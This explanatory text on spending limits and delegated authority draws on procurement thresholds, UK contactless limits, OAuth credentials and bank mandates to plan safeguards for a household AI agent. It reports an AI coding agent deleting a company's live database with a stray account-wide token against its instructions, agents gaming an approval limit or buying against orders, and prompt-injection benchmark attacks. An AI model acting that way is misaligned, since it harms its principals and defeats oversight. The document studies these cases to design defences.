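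Poor review doesn't always lead to much fraud. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) examined a sample of 300 purchases from more than 17 million. It estimated that 22 percent lacked complete approval documents, but found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases. The Department of the Interior had stopped requiring advance approval for most small purchases. GAO recommended that it require documents again, but Interior refused because it believed that this would cost more than it saved, or in Aghion and Tirole's terms, that checking wasn't worth the effort. Interior may be right, but missing documents make fraud harder to find, so a low count of known cases is weaker evidence for its view than it would be if its records were complete.

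### Contracts just below a threshold

A limit can also change what people buy. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) examined US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016 around a higher limit, the simplified acquisition threshold. Contracting officers can work from informal quotations below this threshold, but usually have to run a formal competition with scored proposals above it. When the threshold was $100,000, the number of contracts spiked just below it and dropped sharply above it, a pattern economists call bunching. The government raised the threshold to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011. That year had spikes at both amounts, and in later years the main spike was at $150,000.

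Carril estimates that the higher threshold produced more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, equal to 7.5 percent of all contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. Spending in that range rose by $546 million a year, or 9.1 percent.

Splitting explains little of this spike, which was almost the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once that year. If offices had mainly been splitting large contracts, they would have needed fewer contracts once the threshold went up, but the number of contracts rose. Carril concludes that officials had been trimming some purchases to fit under the threshold and abandoning others.

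Contracts under the stricter procedure performed worse on measures such as delays, cost overruns and terminations. Carril uses a model to estimate that the extra rules impose an average burden of $12,800 per contract and that officials who share the government's aims handle over 82 percent of transactions. On these estimates, the best threshold would be $345,000, close to the $350,000 in force since October 2025. This figure is based on the benefit to agencies, which may value a purchase more than taxpayers do. It also depends on how many officials can be trusted, which varies. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation just below such thresholds in Italian administrations led by appointed officials, but not in those led by elected ones.

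An AI agent that has to ask before spending more than $200 might book a $195 flight with two changes without mentioning a direct flight for $210. The agent would have followed the rule, but the couple would have lost half a day. They could look for the pattern Carril found, an unusual number of payments just under the limit. If they see that pattern, they should find out what the agent is avoiding before deciding whether to raise or lower the limit.

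### Contactless payments from £10 to £100

UK banks introduced contactless cards in 2007 with a limit of £10 per payment. The industry raised it to £15 in 2010, £20 in 2012 and £30 in 2015. It went up to £45 in April 2020, when the pandemic made people reluctant to touch keypads, and to £100 in October 2021. Over those 14 years the limit rose tenfold, while consumer prices rose by roughly 40 percent.

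For part of this period, the regulatory limit and the industry's limit were different. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, sets the rules on when a bank must ask for proof of identity, and banks can choose stricter limits. The FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) reports that the industry's £30 limit was well below the regulatory limit of €50, or about £45. The increase in April 2020 closed that gap. RegAlert's *Amendments to single and cumulative transaction thresholds for contactless payments* reports that the FCA's 2021 change, from £45 to £100 for a single payment and from £130 to £300 for the cumulative total, replaced temporary flexibility from the pandemic. Most banks again raised their limits to the new regulatory maximum. The European Union, whose rules the UK had inherited, kept its limit at €50.

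Most major high street banks let customers choose a lower contactless limit, but the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) cites industry feedback suggesting that fewer than 1 percent of those who can change their limit do so. For nearly everyone else, the regulator's maximum became the limit on their card.

### The largest possible loss

Since a limit on each payment does not cap the total, the rules also limited contactless spending between step-up checks, which usually required the card and its PIN. A bank could ask for the PIN after £300 of contactless spending or after five contactless payments in a row. The FCA's guidance allowed banks to use either test, but not both.

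The table assumes that a thief takes the card just after its owner has entered the PIN, so the bank's count starts at zero. If the owner has spent £200 by contactless since last entering the PIN, a thief facing the £300 test can spend at most £100.

| Rule | Limit per payment | Largest loss if the bank counts money | Largest loss if the bank counts payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2021 | £45 | £130 | £225 (five payments) |
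| October 2021 to March 2026 | £100 | £300 | £500 (five payments) |
| FCA stress test, 2025 | £150 | £450 | £750 (five payments) |
| Option the FCA raised in March 2025 | £200 | £2,000 | £2,000 (ten payments) |
| Since 19 March 2026 | Each bank decides | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum |

The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) reproduces the old rule, which applied the £300 limit to "previous" contactless payments. Read literally, the rule allowed one more payment of up to £100 after earlier ones had reached exactly £300, for a total of £400. But the FCA and UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, both describe £300 as the total. Fares at unattended ticket gates fall under a separate exemption, and a bank that used it did not have to count them towards the £300.

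The choice between limiting the number of payments and limiting their total value matters more. A limit on the number is easier for a customer to follow, but it leaves the largest possible loss proportional to the limit on each payment. When that limit rose from £45 to £100, the largest loss under a five-payment rule rose by £275, though the rule itself had not changed. A bank that limited the total value had to change the total explicitly.

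### Why most banks kept £100

Since 19 March 2026, banks have been allowed to skip the PIN for any contactless payment they identify as low risk, but they must still monitor transactions for fraud. The largest possible loss is unchanged at banks that kept their old settings.

Contactless fraud under the old limits was low compared with other payment fraud. Thieves spent £41.5 million with contactless cards in 2023, 19 percent more than in 2022 but about 6 percent of all unauthorised payment fraud. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) gives a rate of about 1.3p per £100 of contactless spending, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. By March 2026 the contactless rate was 1.2p, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*.

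These rates come from a period when a thief faced a PIN check after a few payments, so they are weak evidence about higher limits. The FCA used a stress test to estimate fraud under higher limits. According to Payment Expert (2025), the test used limits of £150 and £450 and assumed that banks and criminals would respond much as they did in 2021. Fraud could then rise by up to £31.3 million a year, which Payment Expert gives as an increase of 131 percent. That percentage implies a baseline of about £24 million, well below the 2023 total, so the baseline and that total probably don't measure the same thing.

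Banks also pay for most of this fraud, because they must reimburse a customer for an unauthorised payment unless, for example, they can show that the customer acted fraudulently. According to Retail Systems, a customer who doesn't report a loss promptly may have to pay up to £35. A bank that raises its limit to £150 therefore takes on extra losses and gains little, because the average contactless payment is just under £18. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already allow larger payments, because the customer has unlocked the phone with a fingerprint, face or code.

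The need to coordinate gave firms another reason to wait. Payment firms told the FCA that different limits at different banks would confuse shops and customers, and some wanted an industry forum to recommend a common limit. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* said in December 2025 that most firms were likely to keep their limits for the foreseeable future. When the change took effect, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, Santander, Nationwide, Monzo, Revolut and Starling confirmed that they would keep the £100 limit for now.

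### When a higher limit is creep

US federal employees got around a limit that somebody else had set, at their agency's expense. UK cardholders had no need to evade the contactless limit, because they could enter their PIN. Regulators and banks raised it instead, and the banks bore most of the loss from stolen cards.

A higher spending limit does not always mean more authority. After the US threshold rose in 2006 and 2015, employees still had slightly less buying power than in 1994, so their authority had not crept up. The jump to $10,000 did expand their authority, but Congress chose it openly. The 2025 increase falls between these cases. It followed a procedure that a law had set in advance, but rounding added about $2,000 that nobody had justified with evidence about purchases or fraud.

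The UK increases between 2020 and 2021 are less like creep than they first appear, because the regulator reconsidered the limit instead of letting the temporary arrangement continue, and cardholders gained a right to spend without taking on much of the risk. They still resemble creep in that an emergency measure became permanent at more than twice the level, and most cardholders did nothing to accept it.

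The 2026 decision was also deliberate, but it rested on little evidence. The FCA was looking for ways to support economic growth after a request from the prime minister. It received 155 responses from the public, 84 percent of them opposed. People who answer a consultation aren't a random sample, and neither opponents nor supporters supplied data. The FCA did not quantify the wider benefits or risks in its cost-benefit analysis because it assumed that banks would keep their existing limits in the short term. The decision is easier to defend because a bank that raises its limit too far pays for most of the resulting losses, whereas a Tesla owner who texts at the wheel bears the legal risk of Tesla's looser monitoring.

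However, the new contactless rule does not tighten automatically when fraud rises. The FCA says only that a significant rise could indicate that a bank is exempting payments it shouldn't, and that it will monitor the figures. For some online payments, by contrast, a bank that exceeds the FCA's reference fraud rates must stop skipping the identity check until its fraud falls again. Zhang and Zhang's scheme for AI agents is closer to the online rule, because authority below a ceiling can shrink at any time.

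The couple can reasonably raise their agent's budget to keep up with the electricity company's prices. They can also do so if they have checked its past payments and know what a mistake would cost and who would pay. The increase is creep if their limit rises automatically because the agent's provider raised its maximum from $300 to $500 and the app had been set to "maximum" since January.

### A budget for an AI agent

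The six questions for judging a template give the following answers. The last column is one possible budget for the couple's agent.

| Question | Purchase card | Contactless card | The couple's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Amount and type of seller | Amount without a PIN | Amount, payee and kind of purchase |
| Who enforces it? | The bank and an approving official | The bank | The bank, outside the agent's control |
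| Does it cap the total? | Yes, each month | Only until the next PIN | $300 in any 30 days |
| Does it expire? | Usually with the card or the job | With the card | After six months |
| Who can raise it? | The agency, under federal rules | The bank; customers can only choose less | Both partners, after checking invoices |
| Who bears the loss? | Mostly the agency | Mostly the bank | Unclear |

The contactless total is a poor model for an agent in one respect, because it resets whenever the cardholder enters the PIN. That works against a thief, who doesn't know the PIN, but an agent can ask its owners to enter it. If the couple entered a PIN twice a week to clear the agent's requests, a $300 total would allow $2,400 in four weeks. Their monthly total should therefore keep accumulating however many payments they approve, as it does on a purchase card.

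To catch splitting, the bank could add up all payments to the same payee over 30 days and compare the total with the single-purchase limit. The two $450 payments to the roofer would count as $900, and the bank would stop the second one. VA's inspectors could only look for such patterns after the money had been spent. The rule would need an exception for regular bills, and it would miss an agent that paid the roofer and his supplier separately for the same job. Requiring both partners to approve any new payee, as a two-signature rule does for cheques, would prevent some of those cases.

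The couple also need a limit on how much they have to review. They can realistically check ten payments a month in one evening if the invoices are attached. If the agent starts making a hundred, they could let it pay small bills to known companies without review and check everything else, or they could have it buy fewer things. Asking them to approve all hundred would overload them, as VA's officials were.

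It is not settled who bears the losses from an agent's payments. UK banks must reimburse payments that the customer did not authorise, but a bank could argue that a couple who connected the agent authorised whatever it paid within its limits. The caps in the wallets that companies now build for agents reduce the possible loss but don't by themselves determine who bears it. Until that is clear, a budget of $300 a month is sensible only if the couple can afford to lose that much each month.

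## Scoped credentials that limit what an agent can reach

An agent's credentials determine whether it can take actions that spending limits don't cover, such as sending email or deleting files. Online services accept these credentials as proof that a program may use an account. Every credential has a scope, so it can serve as a mandate that the service enforces. But many credentials cover more than the task needs and keep working long after it ends.

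### How OAuth grants access

People once had to give a program their password if they wanted it to read their email. The program could then do anything they could do. To shut it out they had to change the password, which also shut out every other program that used it. OAuth, the standard that Hardt (2012) sets out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lets people approve limited access without sharing the password. If the couple connect their agent to their email, the process runs as follows:

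1. The agent sends them to their email provider's website, along with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading mail.
2. They sign in there and see a consent screen that lists those scopes. The agent never receives the password.
3. If they accept, the provider gives the agent a single-use code, which should expire within ten minutes.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the granted scopes and works for a limited time. In Hardt's example, it lasts an hour.
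5. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the email service checks it before responding.
6. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

A refresh can keep or narrow a token's scope but never widen it, so the agent has to ask the couple again if it needs more access. Google advises developers to request each scope only when the app needs it, so an app should not ask for calendar access until the user presses "Add to Calendar".

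The email service enforces the scope. If the token covers only reading, the service blocks any attempt to send a message, regardless of what the agent has concluded or what instructions a hostile email contains.

### Access that outlives the task

Even if each access token lasts only an hour, an agent that refreshes it hourly from January to the end of June obtains more than 4,300 tokens from one consent screen. Watson's proposal to let apps learn when their access will end, *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2026), notes that OAuth 2.0 has no rules on when refresh tokens expire. Many providers now issue shorter-lived refresh tokens, partly because mail and health data are too sensitive for indefinite access. According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), Google's refresh tokens can stop working after six months without use. An agent that fetches the mail every morning would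 never reach that limit, and automatic expiry on Android has the same weakness.

Scopes can also accumulate, like the unrevoked permissions in *CreepScope*. The sample code in Google's *How to handle granular permissions* requests a refresh token and includes the scopes the user has already granted. If the couple had let an agent built this way send mail and edit the calendar for other tasks, it would prepare the morning summary with a token that can do both. A separate read-only token for the summary would prevent that, but one combined token is less work to program.

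### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, it hit a credential mismatch. To fix this, it looked for a credential that would let it delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the job and sent one command, which deleted the live data in nine seconds.

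Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning that the token could also delete storage, and Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, did not require confirmation. The volume's backups were lost too, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

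Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) confirms that the agent used a long-lived token it had found on the user's machine, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. It also corrects one part of Crane's account. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate backups offsite and later recovered the database with all its data.

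Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that developers could limit a project token to one environment. Crane's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the sign-up flow did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

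Both may be right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where they work but not what they can do there. A token for the staging environment should have kept the agent away from the live volume. But a token for managing a live service's domains has to reach the live environment, where it might still have been able to delete storage. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab describes only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps, as having such detailed permissions.

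Nobody at PocketOS decided that the agent should be able to delete the live database, or gave it the token that let it do so. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so an agent's reach includes every credential it can find as well as those its principal meant it to have. To know what its agent can do, a company has to search its files for credentials as well as check the agent's settings.

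The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions didn't prevent the deletion.

Railway's main change, announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), lets customers undo a deletion through the API for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. This would probably have spared PocketOS most of the damage. It doesn't limit what any token can reach, though, so an agent with account-wide access can still start a deletion, and somebody has to notice within two days. For AI agents, Railway recommends a separate connection with short-lived tokens, where the user picks the workspaces and projects and no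 token is stored on disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### An instruction that never reaches the shop

A token can also permit something that the principal has just forbidden. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, including checkout. The shop fills the order because it receives a valid token but not the user's instruction, which stays with the agent's provider. When the user disputes the charge, the shop has a record of an order from the right account, the provider has a record of the instruction,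 and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

Crane's token was too broad for its intended purpose. The shopping token may suit the user's purchases in general and still be too broad for that afternoon's search. A search-only token that could read the catalogue but not check out would have prevented the order. In October 2026 Anthropic reported cases of its Claude models working around restrictions instead of stopping, so a limit is dependable only if something outside the agent enforces it.

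Luitel suggests that the provider translate each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve the translation before the agent starts, so they could catch a mistake in it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies the user and the AI agent and lists what the agent may do. Payment companies are building signed mandates with a similar aim. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a US bill that would have a federal standards agency identify or develop ways to verify such delegation. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require the shop, the provider and the payment service to keep linked records.

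### Detailed requests and tokens for the next step

A typical scope might be called "payments" and allow any payment from the account. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) extends OAuth so that a program can request one specific action. In its example, the program asks to transfer €123.50 to "Merchant A" and supplies the merchant's account number and a reference. The bank uses these details to ask the user for consent, then enforces what the user approved. The couple could approve $400 to the roofer's account without giving the agent a general power to pay.

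A detailed request can still grant more than it appears to. If one entry lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos", the program gets all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two entries. The standard also defines no general way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. Permission to write includes permission to read at some services but not at others, so each service has to define its own comparison. That makes attenuation hard to check when a grant passes between companies.

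*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can trade its token for one that suits the next step. In one example, a service receives a user's token and swaps it for another that works at a single backend service and expires after 60 seconds. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for them, which is called delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the receiving service sees only the user. A shop that received an impersonation token for the shirt would have no sign that an agent had placed the order.

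Token exchange lets a server issue a token with narrower permissions than the original, but the server may also issue one that is just as broad. The original normally stays valid, and cancelling it doesn't automatically cancel the new one. If several programs have handled a request, the token can list them all, but the receiving service must base its decision on the current one and treat the earlier ones as information only. A bank could therefore see that a request had passed through an unknown shopping agent but could not refuse it for that reason. The standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking this history. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a person.

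Short token lifetimes would have helped PocketOS, because a token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. They do little to stop an agent that has just received a valid token. The deletion took nine seconds, so even the 60-second token in the example would have left enough time for it.

### A delegation budget for a chain of agents

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents, and each handover can spread authority. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway between the agents and their tools that computes what each agent may do. An agent receives only the permissions that its own role allows and that the agent that gave it the task also has. For example, if a coordinator that may read documents and edit calendars passes a task to a booking agent whose role allows editing calendars and making payments, the booking agent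 can only edit calendars. Bans on combining certain actions carry over from one agent to the next, and no agent can remove them.

Each session also has a delegation budget with six ceilings, which cover:

- how many times agents may pass the task on;
- the cumulative blast radius, a score for how much damage the agents' actions could do;
- irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- combinations of actions across different domains, such as email and banking;
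- the cost of computing.

None of the ceilings can rise along the chain. To calculate the blast radius, an organisation rates each resource from 0 to 1 on how many people or systems it affects, how hard a mistake is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. With Muruaga's default weights,

score = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

An email to an outsider scores 0.78, based on ratings of 0.7 for reach, 1.0 for irreversibility (nobody can recall it) and 0.5 for sensitivity. A shared document scores 0.40, a calendar entry 0.14 and a live database 0.88. By default, the ceiling falls by 30 percent with each handover, including the first one from the human.

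Suppose the couple ask a coordinator agent to arrange the roofer's visit, in a session with a total blast radius of 2.00. The coordinator passes the booking to a second agent, which asks a third to set a reminder. The blast radius figures in the table follow Muruaga's default, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Ceiling | Coordinator | Booking agent | Reminder agent |
|---|---|---|---|
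| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cumulative blast radius | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Irreversible actions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Most sensitive data | Bank statements | Roofers' quotes | Appointment times |
| Domains it may combine | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Computing cost | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 |

The coordinator opens a shared document with the quotes. This uses 0.40 and leaves 1.00, enough for an email to an outsider. The booking agent inherits the 0.40 already used, so it has 0.58 left, which is too little to send that email even though it may still take one irreversible action. It adds the visit to the calendar for 0.14. The reminder agent then has 0.686 − 0.54 = 0.146 left, enough for one calendar entry. If a forged message leads it to try to email the bank statements to a stranger, the gateway blocks the email.

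The same arithmetic can also block legitimate work. If the coordinator had opened two documents, the agents would have used 0.94 by the time the reminder agent started. That is more than the reminder agent's ceiling, so it could not have set the reminder.

Muruaga proves that an agent further down the chain can never reach more than the one before it, provided the gateway adds up the budget correctly and scores resources consistently. The proof holds whether or not 0.7 is a sensible factor or 0.78 a sensible score for an email. The scores also don't reflect the details of an action. If the couple's bank account has one score, paying the roofer $50 uses as much of the budget as paying him $5,000, so the agent would still need an ordinary spending limit.

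### Test results for Bounded Agents

Muruaga tested the gateway on public collections of simulated attacks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The tests supplied the attacker's command directly, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded, so the results do not depend on how easily a model can be manipulated.

| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
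| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway did best against two-step theft, such as reading a confidential file and then sending it to an outsider, because it can forbid the combination. It was much weaker when a single permitted action was harmful by itself. In AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 attacks that got through used the same kind of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event.

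Results also depended heavily on the list of forbidden combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the InjecAgent list, 39.9 percent of the data thefts succeeded. The gateway loses its record of past actions when a session ends, so an agent could read the bank statements in one session and email them in the next.

The software also gave the expected answer in all 99 further scenarios, which covered chains with two to eight handovers. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that an organisation would set the rules well. Muruaga also designed the attacks meant to get past the gateway, and corrected faulty policies before the final runs. An organisation that writes its policy before it knows the attacks will probably do worse.

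### Checking relationships at the time of the request

A token records what the principal approved when the server issued it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose instead checking the current relationships between people, agents and files at every request. An agent gets access only if a chain of delegations leads back to a person who may use the resource, and the agent has an active session in the right context, such as a department or project.

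In their example, Alice can view a project's documents. She delegates this access to an agent called Planner until midnight, and Planner lets another agent, DocReader, view the design document. The document contains a hidden instruction to push the project's code to production. DocReader may try to follow it but will fail, because nobody has given it access to the code. If Alice loses access to the documents, DocReader's next request also fails without anyone having to track down a token, unless another authorised person has given DocReader access.

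The framework describes six kinds of delegation: full, limited in scope, subject to conditions, limited in the number of handovers, limited in time, and valid only with several people's approval. The couple could use the last kind to require both partners' consent before an agent pays a new contractor.

Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent with access has a suitable person at the start of its chain. Their experiments measured speed and did not test resistance to attack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, which is still negligible compared with the time a model needs to plan an action.

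The framework does not keep a running total and leaves each organisation to define what counts as a narrower scope. It also has no ban on combinations like Muruaga's. If DocReader's summary repeats the hidden instruction, Planner could ask a coding agent with valid access to push the code, and every check would pass.

| Design | What a grant can specify | Does authority narrow when passed on? | Does it cap a running total? |
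|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes (Hardt) | Kinds of access | A refresh can't widen it; there are no rules for chains of agents | No |
| Detailed requests (Lodderstedt and colleagues) | One payment, payee or file | Only if each service defines the comparison | Only if the service adds one |
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | The next service, scope and lifetime | If the server chooses | No |
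| Delegation budget (Muruaga) | Resources, action types, data and banned combinations | It can never widen | Yes |
| Relationship checks (Ibrahim and Li) | Resources, context, time and approvals | It must trace back to an authorised person; finer limits are up to the organisation | No |

A gateway or relationship check protects only the routes that pass through it. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay when the agent deleted PocketOS's data, but the agent called the API directly. A company that puts a gateway in front of its agents must also keep stray credentials out of their reach, or have the service behind the gateway enforce the same limit.

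### What narrow credentials cost

Services often don't offer a scope as narrow as the task. If the couple's bank has one scope for statements and another for all payments, they can't give their agent permission to pay only the electricity company. They can withhold the payment scope and pay the bill themselves, or grant it and rely on a separate limit at the bank.

Where narrow limits are possible, someone has to write them. For the banking part of AgentDojo, Muruaga sorted 13 tools into six kinds of action and wrote five forbidden pairs and three forbidden sequences. The office tasks, with 32 tools, needed seven pairs and eight sequences. A company's security staff could write such rules, but a household would need a ready-made policy from its bank or agent provider. The provider's choices would then become the household's mandate, much as the default mode does in Claude Code.

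Tight limits also make agents less useful. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack in AgentDojo, the gateway lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. In banking, completion fell from 68.8 percent to 58.8 percent with approvals and to 50.0 percent without them. Some of the loss comes from stopping attacks, but the user sees only that the agent failed to complete a task, such as paying a bill.

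Such failures put pressure on the principal to grant everything. Suppose the agent fails to pay the dentist because its token covers only the electricity company. The couple are busy, the error message is obscure and the settings page offers "full access". Choosing it solves the problem immediately but lets the agent pay anyone from then on. There is little direct evidence of how often people do this, but nearly everyone with a saved shell rule in Claude Code appears to have chosen a very broad one, and Crane got an account-wide token by taking the easiest path through Railway's form.

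A more precise refusal could relieve some of this pressure. A proposed OAuth extension, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), lets a service reply by identifying the exact permission a program lacks, in a form the program can use in its next request. The bank could then ask the couple to approve a $180 payment to the dentist, and they would have no reason to grant access to the whole account. But an agent could also turn every refusal into a new prompt, and people approve frequent prompts with little thought.

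The newest version of Progent, an agent permission system that Muruaga compares with the gateway, automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions but requires explicit approval for changes that widen them. If the couple's bank worked this way, the agent could give up its permission to pay the roofer once he had finished, and only the couple could restore it.

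## Bank mandates, from account signatories to India's UPI Circle

The couple could give their bank a mandate instead of giving their agent a token that covers every payment. A mandate specifies whose payment instructions the bank should follow and within what limits. The bank checks each payment before money leaves the account. Some mandates name the people who may sign for an account, some let a company collect money from it, and some let another person pay from it.

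### Signatories and dual approval

When a business, charity or club opens an account, it tells the bank who may sign and what each signature allows. Accounts commonly require one signature for payments up to a threshold, such as £500, and two for anything larger. Couples with a joint account usually choose between "either to sign" and "both to sign". Online business banking offers the same protection as two signatures through dual approval, in which one user enters a payment and another releases it.

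Two signatures protect against one dishonest or careless person only if both people check. Each may leave the checking to the other, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. Many US banks state in their account terms that they do not enforce two-signature rules on cheques, so a cheque with one signature can still clear.

An AI agent could enter payments, but a person should release them, because a second agent built on the same model may accept the same forged invoice. Dual approval suits rare events, such as a new payee or an unusually large bill, better than routine water bills.

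### Direct Debits and variable recurring payments

A collection mandate, which most UK households know as a Direct Debit, lets an organisation take money from a customer's account. The customer authorises a named organisation to collect, but sets no maximum amount. Customers rely instead on the scheme's published guarantee. The organisation must give notice, normally ten working days, before it changes the amount, date or frequency. If the organisation or the bank makes an error, the bank owes the customer a full and immediate refund. The customer can cancel at any time by contacting the bank.

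The guarantee covers mistakes in collection, such as a wrong date or amount. Direct Debit's *Your rights and safeguards* explains that the guarantee doesn't cover a dispute with the company. *Direct Debit Guarantee*, a customer summary by the debt collection company Lowell, adds that people can't claim a refund because they forgot to cancel or never received the goods. A gym that collects the right fee on the right day can keep it, even if the member has stopped going.

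An agent's mistakes might fall outside such a guarantee. If the couple's agent misreads a dentist's invoice and sends $810 instead of $180, neither the dentist nor the bank has made an error. A bank that wanted to offer the same protection for agents would have to decide whether to refund an agent's errors and whether to recover the money from the agent's provider.

Variable recurring payments, part of the UK's open banking system, have the ceilings that Direct Debits lack. The customer approves a mandate once, at the bank, and a payment company can then start payments of varying size. The mandate sets a maximum for each payment and another for each period, such as a week or a month, and it can include an expiry date. The bank rejects any payment that would exceed a limit. For example, with maximums of £120 a payment and £300 a month, a company could take £120 twice in a month but then only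 £60 more.

Like any limit that restarts each month, the period maximum can be spent in full just before it restarts and again just after. The Direct Debit Guarantee doesn't cover these payments. The largest UK banks first had to offer them for transfers between a customer's own accounts, and the use of these payments for ordinary bills has developed more slowly.

### India's rules for recurring payments

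The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, combines ceilings with advance notice. Its rules cover recurring payments by card, prepaid wallet or the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people pay from their bank accounts by phone. RBI's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April, sets out the process:

1. The customer registers the mandate with a step-up check. Every mandate has a validity period, and if the amount varies, the customer can set a maximum for each payment.
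2. At least 24 hours before each debit, the bank or card issuer sends a notice with the company's name, the amount and the time.
3. The customer can refuse that payment or end the mandate, which takes another step-up check.
4. A payment above ₹15,000 (about $160) goes through only with a step-up check. For insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills, the threshold is ₹100,000 (about $1,050).
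5. The bank or issuer sends a second notice after the debit.

A day's notice gives the customer time to stop a mistaken payment, which is easier than recovering the money. However, under the Indian rule, refusing a payment takes more effort than letting it through. The rule prevents a thief with the customer's phone from cancelling their insurance, but it also favors whatever the mandate already allows. Progent asks for approval only to widen an AI agent's permissions, so narrowing them needs no approval.

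Customers may also start to ignore the notices because they get so many. A household with four monthly bills receives eight messages a month, nearly all about payments with nothing wrong. A Direct Debit customer gets a notice when something changes, so it is more likely to be worth reading.

RBI has raised the threshold for the step-up check three times:

| Date | Largest recurring payment without a step-up check |
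|---|---|
| August 2019 | ₹2,000 |
| January 2021 | ₹5,000 |
| June 2022 | ₹15,000 |
| December 2023 | ₹100,000 for the three exceptions, ₹15,000 for everything else |

The general threshold rose to seven and a half times its original level in under three years, while Indian consumer prices rose by roughly 20 percent. RBI's *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions*, the circular behind the 2021 increase, cites requests from stakeholders and the protection customers already had. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, passed the 2022 increase on to banks in *RuPay AutoPay AFA Limit enhancement and compliance*. RBI chose each increase openly, so for the regulator this was not authority creep. But a customer who had used the check as a reminder to look at a ₹10,000 bill probably lost that reminder in 2022 without choosing to.

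The 2026 framework exempts automatic top-ups for road-toll tags and transit cards from the 24-hour notice. These top-ups, which RBI's *Processing of e-mandates for recurring transactions* brought under the rules in August 2024, happen whenever the balance falls below an amount the customer has set. Advance notice would be more useful to the couple if an AI agent ordered their groceries whenever supplies ran low, because groceries vary far more than toll charges. But a regulator might be tempted to exempt the agent too, because its payments would be similarly irregular.

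### How UPI Circle works

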